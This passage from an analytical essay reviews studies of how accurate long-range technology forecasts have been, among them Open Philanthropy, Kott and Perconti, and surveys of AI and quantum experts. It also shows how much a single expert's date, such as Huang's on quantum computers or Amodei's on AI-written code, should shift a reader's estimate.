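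Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but experts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. In the case of HP's memristor, for example, Williams was right that companies would sell resistive memory but wrong about the year.

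Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others, but the data do not show why. The 2012 sample gave similar results for method and lead time. Six of its eight methods did significantly better than a random guess, according to New Space Economy, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. Even a short-term forecast based on good data can easily be wrong.

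Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is evidence against the assumption that technology always takes longer than people say. But their comparison probably left out forecasts of events that hadn't happened, because measuring how early or late a forecast was requires the year of the event. If so, it left out some of the forecasts that were far too early.

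### A comparison of methods that was partly a comparison of books

Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The forecasts came from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen, most of them from governments and international organisations. Mullins's researchers looked for at least two independent sources on each outcome, and a senior analyst checked their work. They could judge 435 of the 769 forecasts they extracted, and 152 of those (35%) met the 30% rule.

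| Method | Correct forecasts | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The last column shows why the gap between the first row and the last is weaker evidence for trends over experts than it seems. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single report that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. If their panel was unusually bad or their questions unusually hard, expert forecasting would look less accurate than it is. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents that differed greatly. NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68% of the time, while a United Nations study of agriculture was right in only two cases out of ten. The third document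 was about the growth of cities, which is fairly easy to forecast because population changes slowly.

Forecasts in the same document also share assumptions, so 61 of them provide much less evidence than 61 independent forecasts would. The ranking agrees with the earlier Defense Department studies, which used many more documents, and this agreement is stronger evidence for the ranking than the table is.

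Unlike the earlier work, the follow-up found little difference in accuracy between lead times of ten years and longer ones. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those for 11–20 years 33%, and those for more than 20 years 36%. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues had found for long lead times. Open Philanthropy had picked these documents partly for their analytical rigour, so their forecasts may have been better than average. It's also possible that accuracy falls during the first ten years and then levels off.

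Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Its author objects that the 30% rule treats every statement as a prediction of when something will first happen, which gives strange results for forecasts that meant something else. He is also unconvinced by the random guesses the consultants compared the forecasts with. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and so had little reason to play it down, which gives this criticism some weight.

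### A more favourable count of military forecasts

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more optimistic result. Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and extracted 81 statements about ground warfare from five groups of sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army judged the statements, and at least four of them judged each one.

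The judges asked whether the technology had reached readiness level 8, meaning that the final product had passed its tests. They also accepted a product on sale or an experimental system in use, in any technologically developed country. Judges could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-true statement. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The average score was 0.76.

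As in Albright's study, forecasts about information were the most accurate. Forecasts about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The least accurate category, weapons used against visible targets, scored 0.50. It included forecasts that aircraft would carry powerful lasers by 2020 and one that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would.

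Kott and Perconti compare their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a new kind of drone would arrive in 2020. The lead time is 24 years, so the 30% rule allows an error of about seven years either way, from 2013 to early 2027. The table applies that rule to the forecast, then Kott and Perconti's deadline, then Wise's standard.

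| What happened to the drone | Within 30% of the lead time | Ready by the predicted year | Fulfilled or in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in 2005 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Ready in 2015 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Ready in 2024 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Still in development in 2030 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts against a deadline, so they did not penalise predictions for being too late. A forecast that a technology would be ready in 2020 would get full marks even if it was ready in 1999, although anyone who had relied on that forecast would have been caught by surprise. They also counted a technology as ready once there was one successful system anywhere, even if it was not widely used.

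Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made the test harder for the forecasts to pass. They removed qualifications, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". They also published in July 2018, before the forecasts' deadline, so a few more technologies may have qualified in time. But Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and the laboratory's work depends on the belief that long-term research can be planned. Judges with no connection to military research might have been stricter about what counted as ready.

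The study is still good evidence that informed people can describe the technology of 20 or 30 years ahead. It provides much less evidence about whether they can predict when that technology will arrive, which fits the finding that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when.

TechCast, a forecasting service founded by William Halal, reports better results on timing. It predicts the year when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti cite Halal's finding that forecasts made ten years ahead were off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other. That would count as a success by the standards of most of the studies above, but Halal was also reporting his own service's accuracy, and experts apparently judged when adoption had reached 30%.

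### Falling costs and first arrivals

Someone forecasting the cost of an existing product can measure how fast its price has fallen, and a small error in that rate causes only a small error in the forecast. A system that has never existed has no price history to measure. Its arrival may depend on a component that nobody has listed, and it may never arrive.

A large error in a cost forecast can mean a fairly small error in the date when a technology reaches a given cost. Suppose a device costs $100 and a forecaster expects the cost to fall by 20% a year, reaching about $11 in ten years. If it falls by 25% a year instead, it will be under $6 by then, so the forecast is almost twice the actual cost. But the device reaches $11 after nearly eight years, only about two years earlier than forecast.

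Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested experts against statistical models on this easier kind of problem. They studied six energy technologies that had both past expert forecasts and known 2019 costs. Some models extended the cost trend over time, and others used Wright's law. The researchers gave the models only the data available in various past years, then compared all the forecasts with the 2019 costs. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

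Each forecast included a range that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the real cost, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a research institute involved in the work.

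Expert and model forecasts were both too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, making progress faster than past rates suggested. These results show that a shared cause can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, but six related technologies in one period are not enough evidence that experts or models always underestimate progress.

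Overconfidence among experts is a wider problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that real values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. In 2015, for example, researchers asked wind power specialists for a cost so low that it had only a 10% chance of coming true. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* found that even those estimates were wrong.

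Still, models need data, and the developer of a new kind of AI system may have none. CMCC notes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, published in 2024 by another group of researchers, describes a compromise. The researchers ask how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised, rather than asking experts for a future cost. They then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

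This method uses an expert's knowledge of the design to choose a reference class, so the expert doesn't have to guess about timing. It could help forecast how fast a new AI chip will get cheaper once it is in production, but not when the first chip will work.

### Repeated surveys on quantum computers and AI

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, regularly asks specialists how likely quantum computers are to become able to break widely used encryption within various time frames. These are forecasts of when a capability will first arrive, and progress in hardware and software can partly substitute for each other. Manufacturers build machines with more qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, while researchers find algorithms that need fewer.

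The survey therefore shows how experts change their probabilities as both components improve, but comparing editions takes care because each edition's ten-year period ends later than the last one's. An expert might be sure that the machine will arrive between 2031 and 2050 and consider every year equally likely, at 5% each. In 2025, she would give a 25% chance of arrival within ten years, and in 2030 she would give 50% without having changed her mind.

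We should compare the two editions' forecasts for the same calendar year. Her probability for 2035 is 25% in both, though this was a ten-year forecast in the first edition and a five-year forecast in the second. We should also include only experts who answered both times, because a new panel can change the average even if nobody changes their opinion.

Surveys about AI can be scored sooner because they often ask about measurable progress over short periods. In 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people. Their medians were close to the actual results on most AI benchmarks, but they underestimated the revenue of AI companies by nearly half. That could still be only a moderate error in timing, because if a quantity triples every year, a forecast of half its actual value is about seven and a half months behind.

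The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress substantially. Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected too little spending on training. The energy forecasts erred in the same direction, and investment in that field also grew faster than people expected. However, benchmarks measure performance under test conditions, so an expert can be too pessimistic about benchmark results and still be right that a reliable product is years away.

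### Forecasts that the samples leave out

Analysts can score only forecasts that are clear enough to check. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy asks whether a machine that could only pass an IQ test would count, or one that could beat people at chess. The same report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon. Mullins points out that the bazooka had existed since 1942, so her researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. About 41% of the forecasts her researchers settled needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

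Many forecasts also can't be scored because nobody can find the necessary facts. In the 2018 study, the researchers settled only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and 35% of those 435 were correct. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unsettled forecast was wrong and 63% if every one was right. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough to hide a real difference between methods.

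A forecast is more likely to enter a sample if someone published it, libraries kept it and later readers thought it worth discussing, so forecasts that companies made privately are almost entirely absent. Kott and Perconti add that their study ignored technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, which means a forecaster who predicted three inventions correctly and failed to foresee thirty others would score 100%.

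Judges can disagree about how accurate forecasts were. Ray Kurzweil rated his own predictions 78% accurate, while the blog post *Futurist predictions* gives him 7%. The two scores may cover different sets of predictions, but a gap this large probably also reflects different standards. In Kott and Perconti's study, the judges shared a definition of readiness, but one still gave the forecast of an unmanned tank or gun a zero while most of the others gave it full marks.

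A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. One of the long-range studies that Kott and Perconti cite examined 18 statements about mental health care, half predicted to come true by 2011 and half not. Thirteen of the predictions (72%) were right, but coin tosses would have got about nine right. Most technology forecasts have no such chance baseline, and the forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so we can't test their calibration either. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since Open Philanthropy found that even the best-known long-range studies had no apparent plan to check the results.

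The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political and economic forecasts. He asked experts precise questions with fixed sets of possible answers, so he knew in advance how well random guessing would do. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, though less steeply than Open Philanthropy's author had expected. Open Philanthropy looked for a study of varied forecasts over ten years or more that met the same standards, but did not find one.

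## Why one person's date without published evidence is a weak guide

Large samples give average success rates, but people usually have to judge one forecast at a time. If a well-known engineer says in an interview that a new kind of system will be ready in ten years, but offers no data, model or reasons that anyone could check, readers should move only a little from whatever estimate they already had good reason to hold. The engineer may know a great deal, and the date may be right, but readers can't tell whether it is a careful estimate or a guess.

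### How far one date should move an estimate

Suppose a reader initially thinks the system has a 20% chance of being ready within ten years, perhaps based on similar projects. An engineer then says it will be ready by then. How much the reader should change the estimate depends on how likely the engineer would be to say this if it were true and if it were false.

Suppose 20 of 100 such systems will be ready within ten years. If the engineer says "within ten years" about 80% of the systems that will be ready by then and 60% of those that won't, she says it about 16 of the 20 successes and 48 of the 80 failures. Only 16 of those 64 systems are ready within ten years, so her statement raises the estimate from 20% to 25%. If she said it about only 30% of the failures, the 16 successes would be mixed with 24 failures, and her statement would raise the estimate to 40%.

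| Says "within ten years" when it is true | Says it when it is false | Estimate after she says it | Estimate after she says it will take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |

A reader learns nothing from an engineer who always gives the same answer. If an engineer is usually optimistic, the reader learns more from her doubt than from her enthusiasm. In the middle row, her doubt nearly halves the estimate.

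Several people's forecasts can be stronger evidence than one person's. If three independent engineers like the one in the middle row all said "within ten years", they would raise the estimate to 37%. If two of them were repeating what the third had said at a conference, the estimate should stay at 25%.

Published evidence helps the reader judge which row applies. If the engineer publishes a component model, for example, other specialists can check whether the model would have given ten years for almost any system. It may also contain measurements that change the estimate regardless of who wrote the model.

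### Why speakers give early dates that are false

Bold dates get more attention than cautious ones. Suppose the forecasts of 100 specialists are spread evenly between 5 and 55 years, with a median of 30. If journalists quote only the 10 earliest, readers see forecasts of 5 to 10 years and may mistake them for the opinion of the whole field.

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced early AI forecasts to their sources in a report for Open Philanthropy and found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected such machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The magazine article is still a common source for stories about early AI hype.

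Speakers may also gain from an early date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) shows a 2017 list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen of the dates had passed by the start of 2026, and by his count none of those 18 forecasts had come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count taxis that call on remote staff for help, as Waymo's do. Car companies were competing for investors and engineers, which gave their executives a reason to name an early date whether or not they believed it. A date from a speaker with such an interest may still be right, but the interest makes the speaker more likely to give that date when it is false, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

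If the wording is vague, the speaker can also claim success for almost any outcome. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied dates for human-level AI, had to decide whether "during this century" meant a range of years or a deadline. Few people check such dates. Musk's dates for self-driving cars are an exception because so many customers paid for the technology.

Forecasters don't learn from their mistakes if nobody scores their forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts tend to judge well, and one of the most important is quick feedback. Someone who starts making ten-year forecasts at 30, one at a time, will have seen only three results by 60.

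Readers can't update a predicted date if they don't know the reasons for it. Markram, for example, predicted that a brain could be simulated within ten years. He explained only after that date had passed that it had depended on other laboratories sharing their data.

The mathematician Jack Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass human intelligence around 1978. By 1970 his date was about 1994, so the wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Armstrong and Sotala give his 1962 date as an example of a forecast based simply on feeling. A reader in 1970 could not tell what had changed Good's mind or whether it would change again.

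### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 dates from experts, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years away when given, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 dates from non-experts, such as journalists and writers. The experts also disagreed with each other, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise added anything.

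This is good evidence that most of the experts were wrong, because dates fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth. It is weaker evidence that experts are no better than anyone else, because two groups can give similar dates on average even if one contains more accurate forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge this. They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so that group couldn't include recent long-range predictions.

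Another popular explanation for the dates people predict is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data didn't support this explanation.

AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, objected to the use of midpoints. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but under Armstrong's rule their dates could be 50 years apart. AI Impacts edited the dataset to record the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, which moved the median from 2030 to 2037. This rule can also mislead, because someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The seven-year change is small compared with the disagreement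 among experts, so the finding that experts disagree still holds.

In the reanalysis, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups contained only 13 and 16 people, but the 18-year gap suggests that a researcher's field is a good predictor of the date they will give. This may be because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

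AI Impacts also compared these public statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys gave later medians, by 7, 11 and 23 years, three fell within the expected range, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at around a decade, which is high for such mixed results, but we would expect surveys to give later dates if people with surprising views speak up more often.

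The 95 dates are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the AI forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Agreement within any of these groups could come from shared ideas.

### Jensen Huang and useful quantum computers

On 7 January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that 15 years for "very useful" quantum computers would probably be early and 30 late, but that "a whole bunch of us" would believe 20. The range was better than a single date because it showed roughly how uncertain he was. However, he didn't define "very useful" or publish a calculation behind the range.

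The next day, shares in Rigetti Computing fell 46% in early trading, according to Axios' *Quantum computing stock bubble pops after Nvidia CEO warning* (2025). IonQ's fell about 29%, according to Bloomberg's *Quantum computing stocks drop as Nvidia CEO sees use years away* (2025). If a future profit loses 10% of its present value for each year of delay, a 46% fall corresponds to a delay of about six years. That is a large change to make because of one remark, although many sellers may simply have expected other people to sell.

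The fall doesn't show that Huang was right. Rigetti's shares had risen more than 1,800% in a year, so even after falling 46% they cost about ten times as much as they had a year earlier. Investors may have had little evidence for either the high price or the sudden drop.

His forecast also changed as others repeated it. Reuters' *Quantum computing stocks take a hit as Nvidia CEO predicts long road* (2025) reported that he thought "practical use", possibly a lower standard than "very useful", was two decades away. Digital Watch's *Quantum breakthrough could be just years away* gave his view as "at least 15 years". It also reported a survey in which 83% of quantum specialists expected "quantum utility", the point when quantum computers beat ordinary ones on real problems, within ten years. The specialists and Huang might not have disagreed, since a machine could beat ordinary computers on one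 valuable problem long before it was very useful in general.

In March, Huang invited several quantum companies on stage at an Nvidia conference. He said he hadn't known that any of them were publicly traded when he made his January remark, and asked, "How can a quantum company be public?" (Fortune, *Nvidia CEO says he was surprised that publicly held quantum firms exist*, 2025). Quantum shares fell again around the event (Dyos, *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations*, 2025).

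In June, Huang told an audience in Paris that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and could help solve some interesting problems in the coming years. We can't tell how far he had changed his forecast, or why. The new date sounds much earlier, but "interesting" problems may be easier than "very useful" ones.

### Dario Amodei and AI-written code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much shorter-term forecast on 10 March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

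He didn't say whose code he meant. These are some later figures:

| Date of figure | Code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% |
| About October 2025 | Anthropic, merged code | About 50%, by an outside estimate |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90%, according to the company |
| January 2026 | Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code | About 29% |
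| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | More than 80%, according to the company |

Merged code is code that programmers have added to their company's shared programs. Fortune (2026) is the source of the first figure, both January figures and a statement that AI wrote about 90% of one Anthropic product. The last figure in the table is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin about programming in general, but at Anthropic it was too early and got the direction and rough size of the change right. AI had written only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, found the forecast less wrong than expected, after the blog had saved it for a year expecting to laugh at it. A reader who had ignored Amodei completely in March 2025 would have been badly surprised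 by what happened at Anthropic.

The outside estimate of 50% is from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees. Redwood Research found that some teams had reached 90% but most had not. Counting every script that someone ran once and threw away would bring the company's share closer to 90%. Amodei had said that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research thought he had an incentive to exaggerate, because the claim made both his forecast and AI progress look better.

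Redwood Research interprets Amodei's original forecast as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and estimates that a sceptic would have earned slightly more than one "bit" of credit when it failed. One bit means that the sceptic gave failure twice the probability Amodei did. A sceptic who put the chance of failure at 80%, for example, would have given it 2.3 times Amodei's implied 35%. One miss is therefore a reason to trust his next forecast somewhat less, but not to dismiss it.

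The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company admits this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

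Amodei later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size would be good for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the period his forecast about code covered. In the March 2025 talk where he made the code forecast, he also said, with 70 or 80% confidence, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. He based this on the trend of improvement since 2019. Readers can start checking that forecast in March 2027, and the stated confidence will help them decide how much a miss should count.

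### Private knowledge and published mistakes

Insiders often know things that outsiders don't. Huang's date for Nvidia's Rubin chips was right, and he had access to the designs, the suppliers and the budget. He had no such control over other companies' quantum computers. Amodei's forecast was also much more accurate for his own company than for everyone else.

In the example with 100 systems, hearing "within ten years" from an insider who would say it in only 10% of the false cases would raise the estimate from 20% to 67%. But if the reader thinks the speaker is equally likely to be this insider or a promoter who would say it in 80% of the false cases, the average across false cases is 45%, and the estimate rises to only 31%. Insiders who want to be believed can publish part of what they know, such as monthly test results, without revealing the design.

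Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that mainly needs time and money from work that needs a new idea. Managers are often good at estimating how long the first kind will take, though less so for projects they are directly involved in. An insider's private knowledge is much less of an advantage when the system depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

Published models can fail badly too, and someone relying on careful intuition could have given a better date than Biological Anchors did. But other forecasters were able to find the faulty input in that model and recalculate the result.

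Readers can correct Brooks's estimate in a way they can't correct Huang's 20 years, because Brooks gives the figures behind it. He notes that the largest number a quantum computer had factored grew from 4 bits in 2001 to 35 bits by late 2024. At that rate, he writes, it could take another 500 years to break the smallest version of RSA encryption in commercial use, which has 1,024 bits. His figures give more than 700 years, since the remaining 989 bits would arrive at about 1.35 a year. Readers can also object that better error correction might speed up progress suddenly, which would make both estimates far too long.

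### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He explained in his scorecard of 1 January 2020 that he wanted to slow down other people's unrealistic expectations (Brooks (2020)). He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, that others would happen no earlier than a certain year, and that a few wouldn't happen in his lifetime, meaning before 2050. He keeps the original predictions and marks each one as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

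In 2026, he judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In 2018, for instance, he thought electric cars might reach 30% of US car sales as early as 2027, which some readers considered absurdly late. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also expected conversational programs with a long-term memory to be in use by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic.

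He was too cautious about driverless taxis. He predicted that a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would start in a major US city no earlier than 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years before that date. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because people in a control centre sometimes help the cars and passengers can't choose their stops quite as freely as with a human driver. But passengers may care more about whether there is a driver in the car, and by that standard his prediction was off by at least eight years.

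He also admits that he didn't foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

Many of Brooks's predictions were easy to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so a forecast that is far too optimistic still counts as accurate. Brooks predicted that robots able to give old people several kinds of physical help would arrive no earlier than 2028. He has already marked this as correct, although he now thinks they are much further away and calls his earlier view far too optimistic. Kott and Perconti's deadlines had the opposite bias, since a deadline is wrong only if the event happens after it.

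Brooks also scores his own predictions, and he sometimes changes the criteria. In his mid-2026 update, he decided to count taxis with remote helpers towards his prediction about 50 US cities, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong (Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). His date for the first limited driverless taxi service is 2022 in the 2020 scorecard but 2021 in the 2026 one, probably because of a copying error.

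Readers can find these problems because Brooks has kept the whole record public. Someone who thinks he is too lenient can rescore the predictions and decide how much weight to give the 19 that are still open. But he gives no probabilities, so nobody can test his calibration.

### Questions to ask about a date

A reader can ask these questions about any date that comes without published evidence:

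- What could a customer or an independent tester observe on that date that they can't observe today?
- Is there an even chance of success by that year, or is it the earliest plausible one? What are the chances five years earlier and five years later?
- Which component will be ready last, and does the speaker control it?
- Would the speaker have given the same date if the system were really twenty years away?
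- Who would lose money, funding or reputation if the speaker named a later date?
- What dates did the speaker give five or ten years ago, and who has checked them?
- Do colleagues whom nobody quoted give similar dates in surveys?
- What could happen in the next two years that would make the speaker change the date?
- Would the reasons still be convincing if an unknown person had given them?
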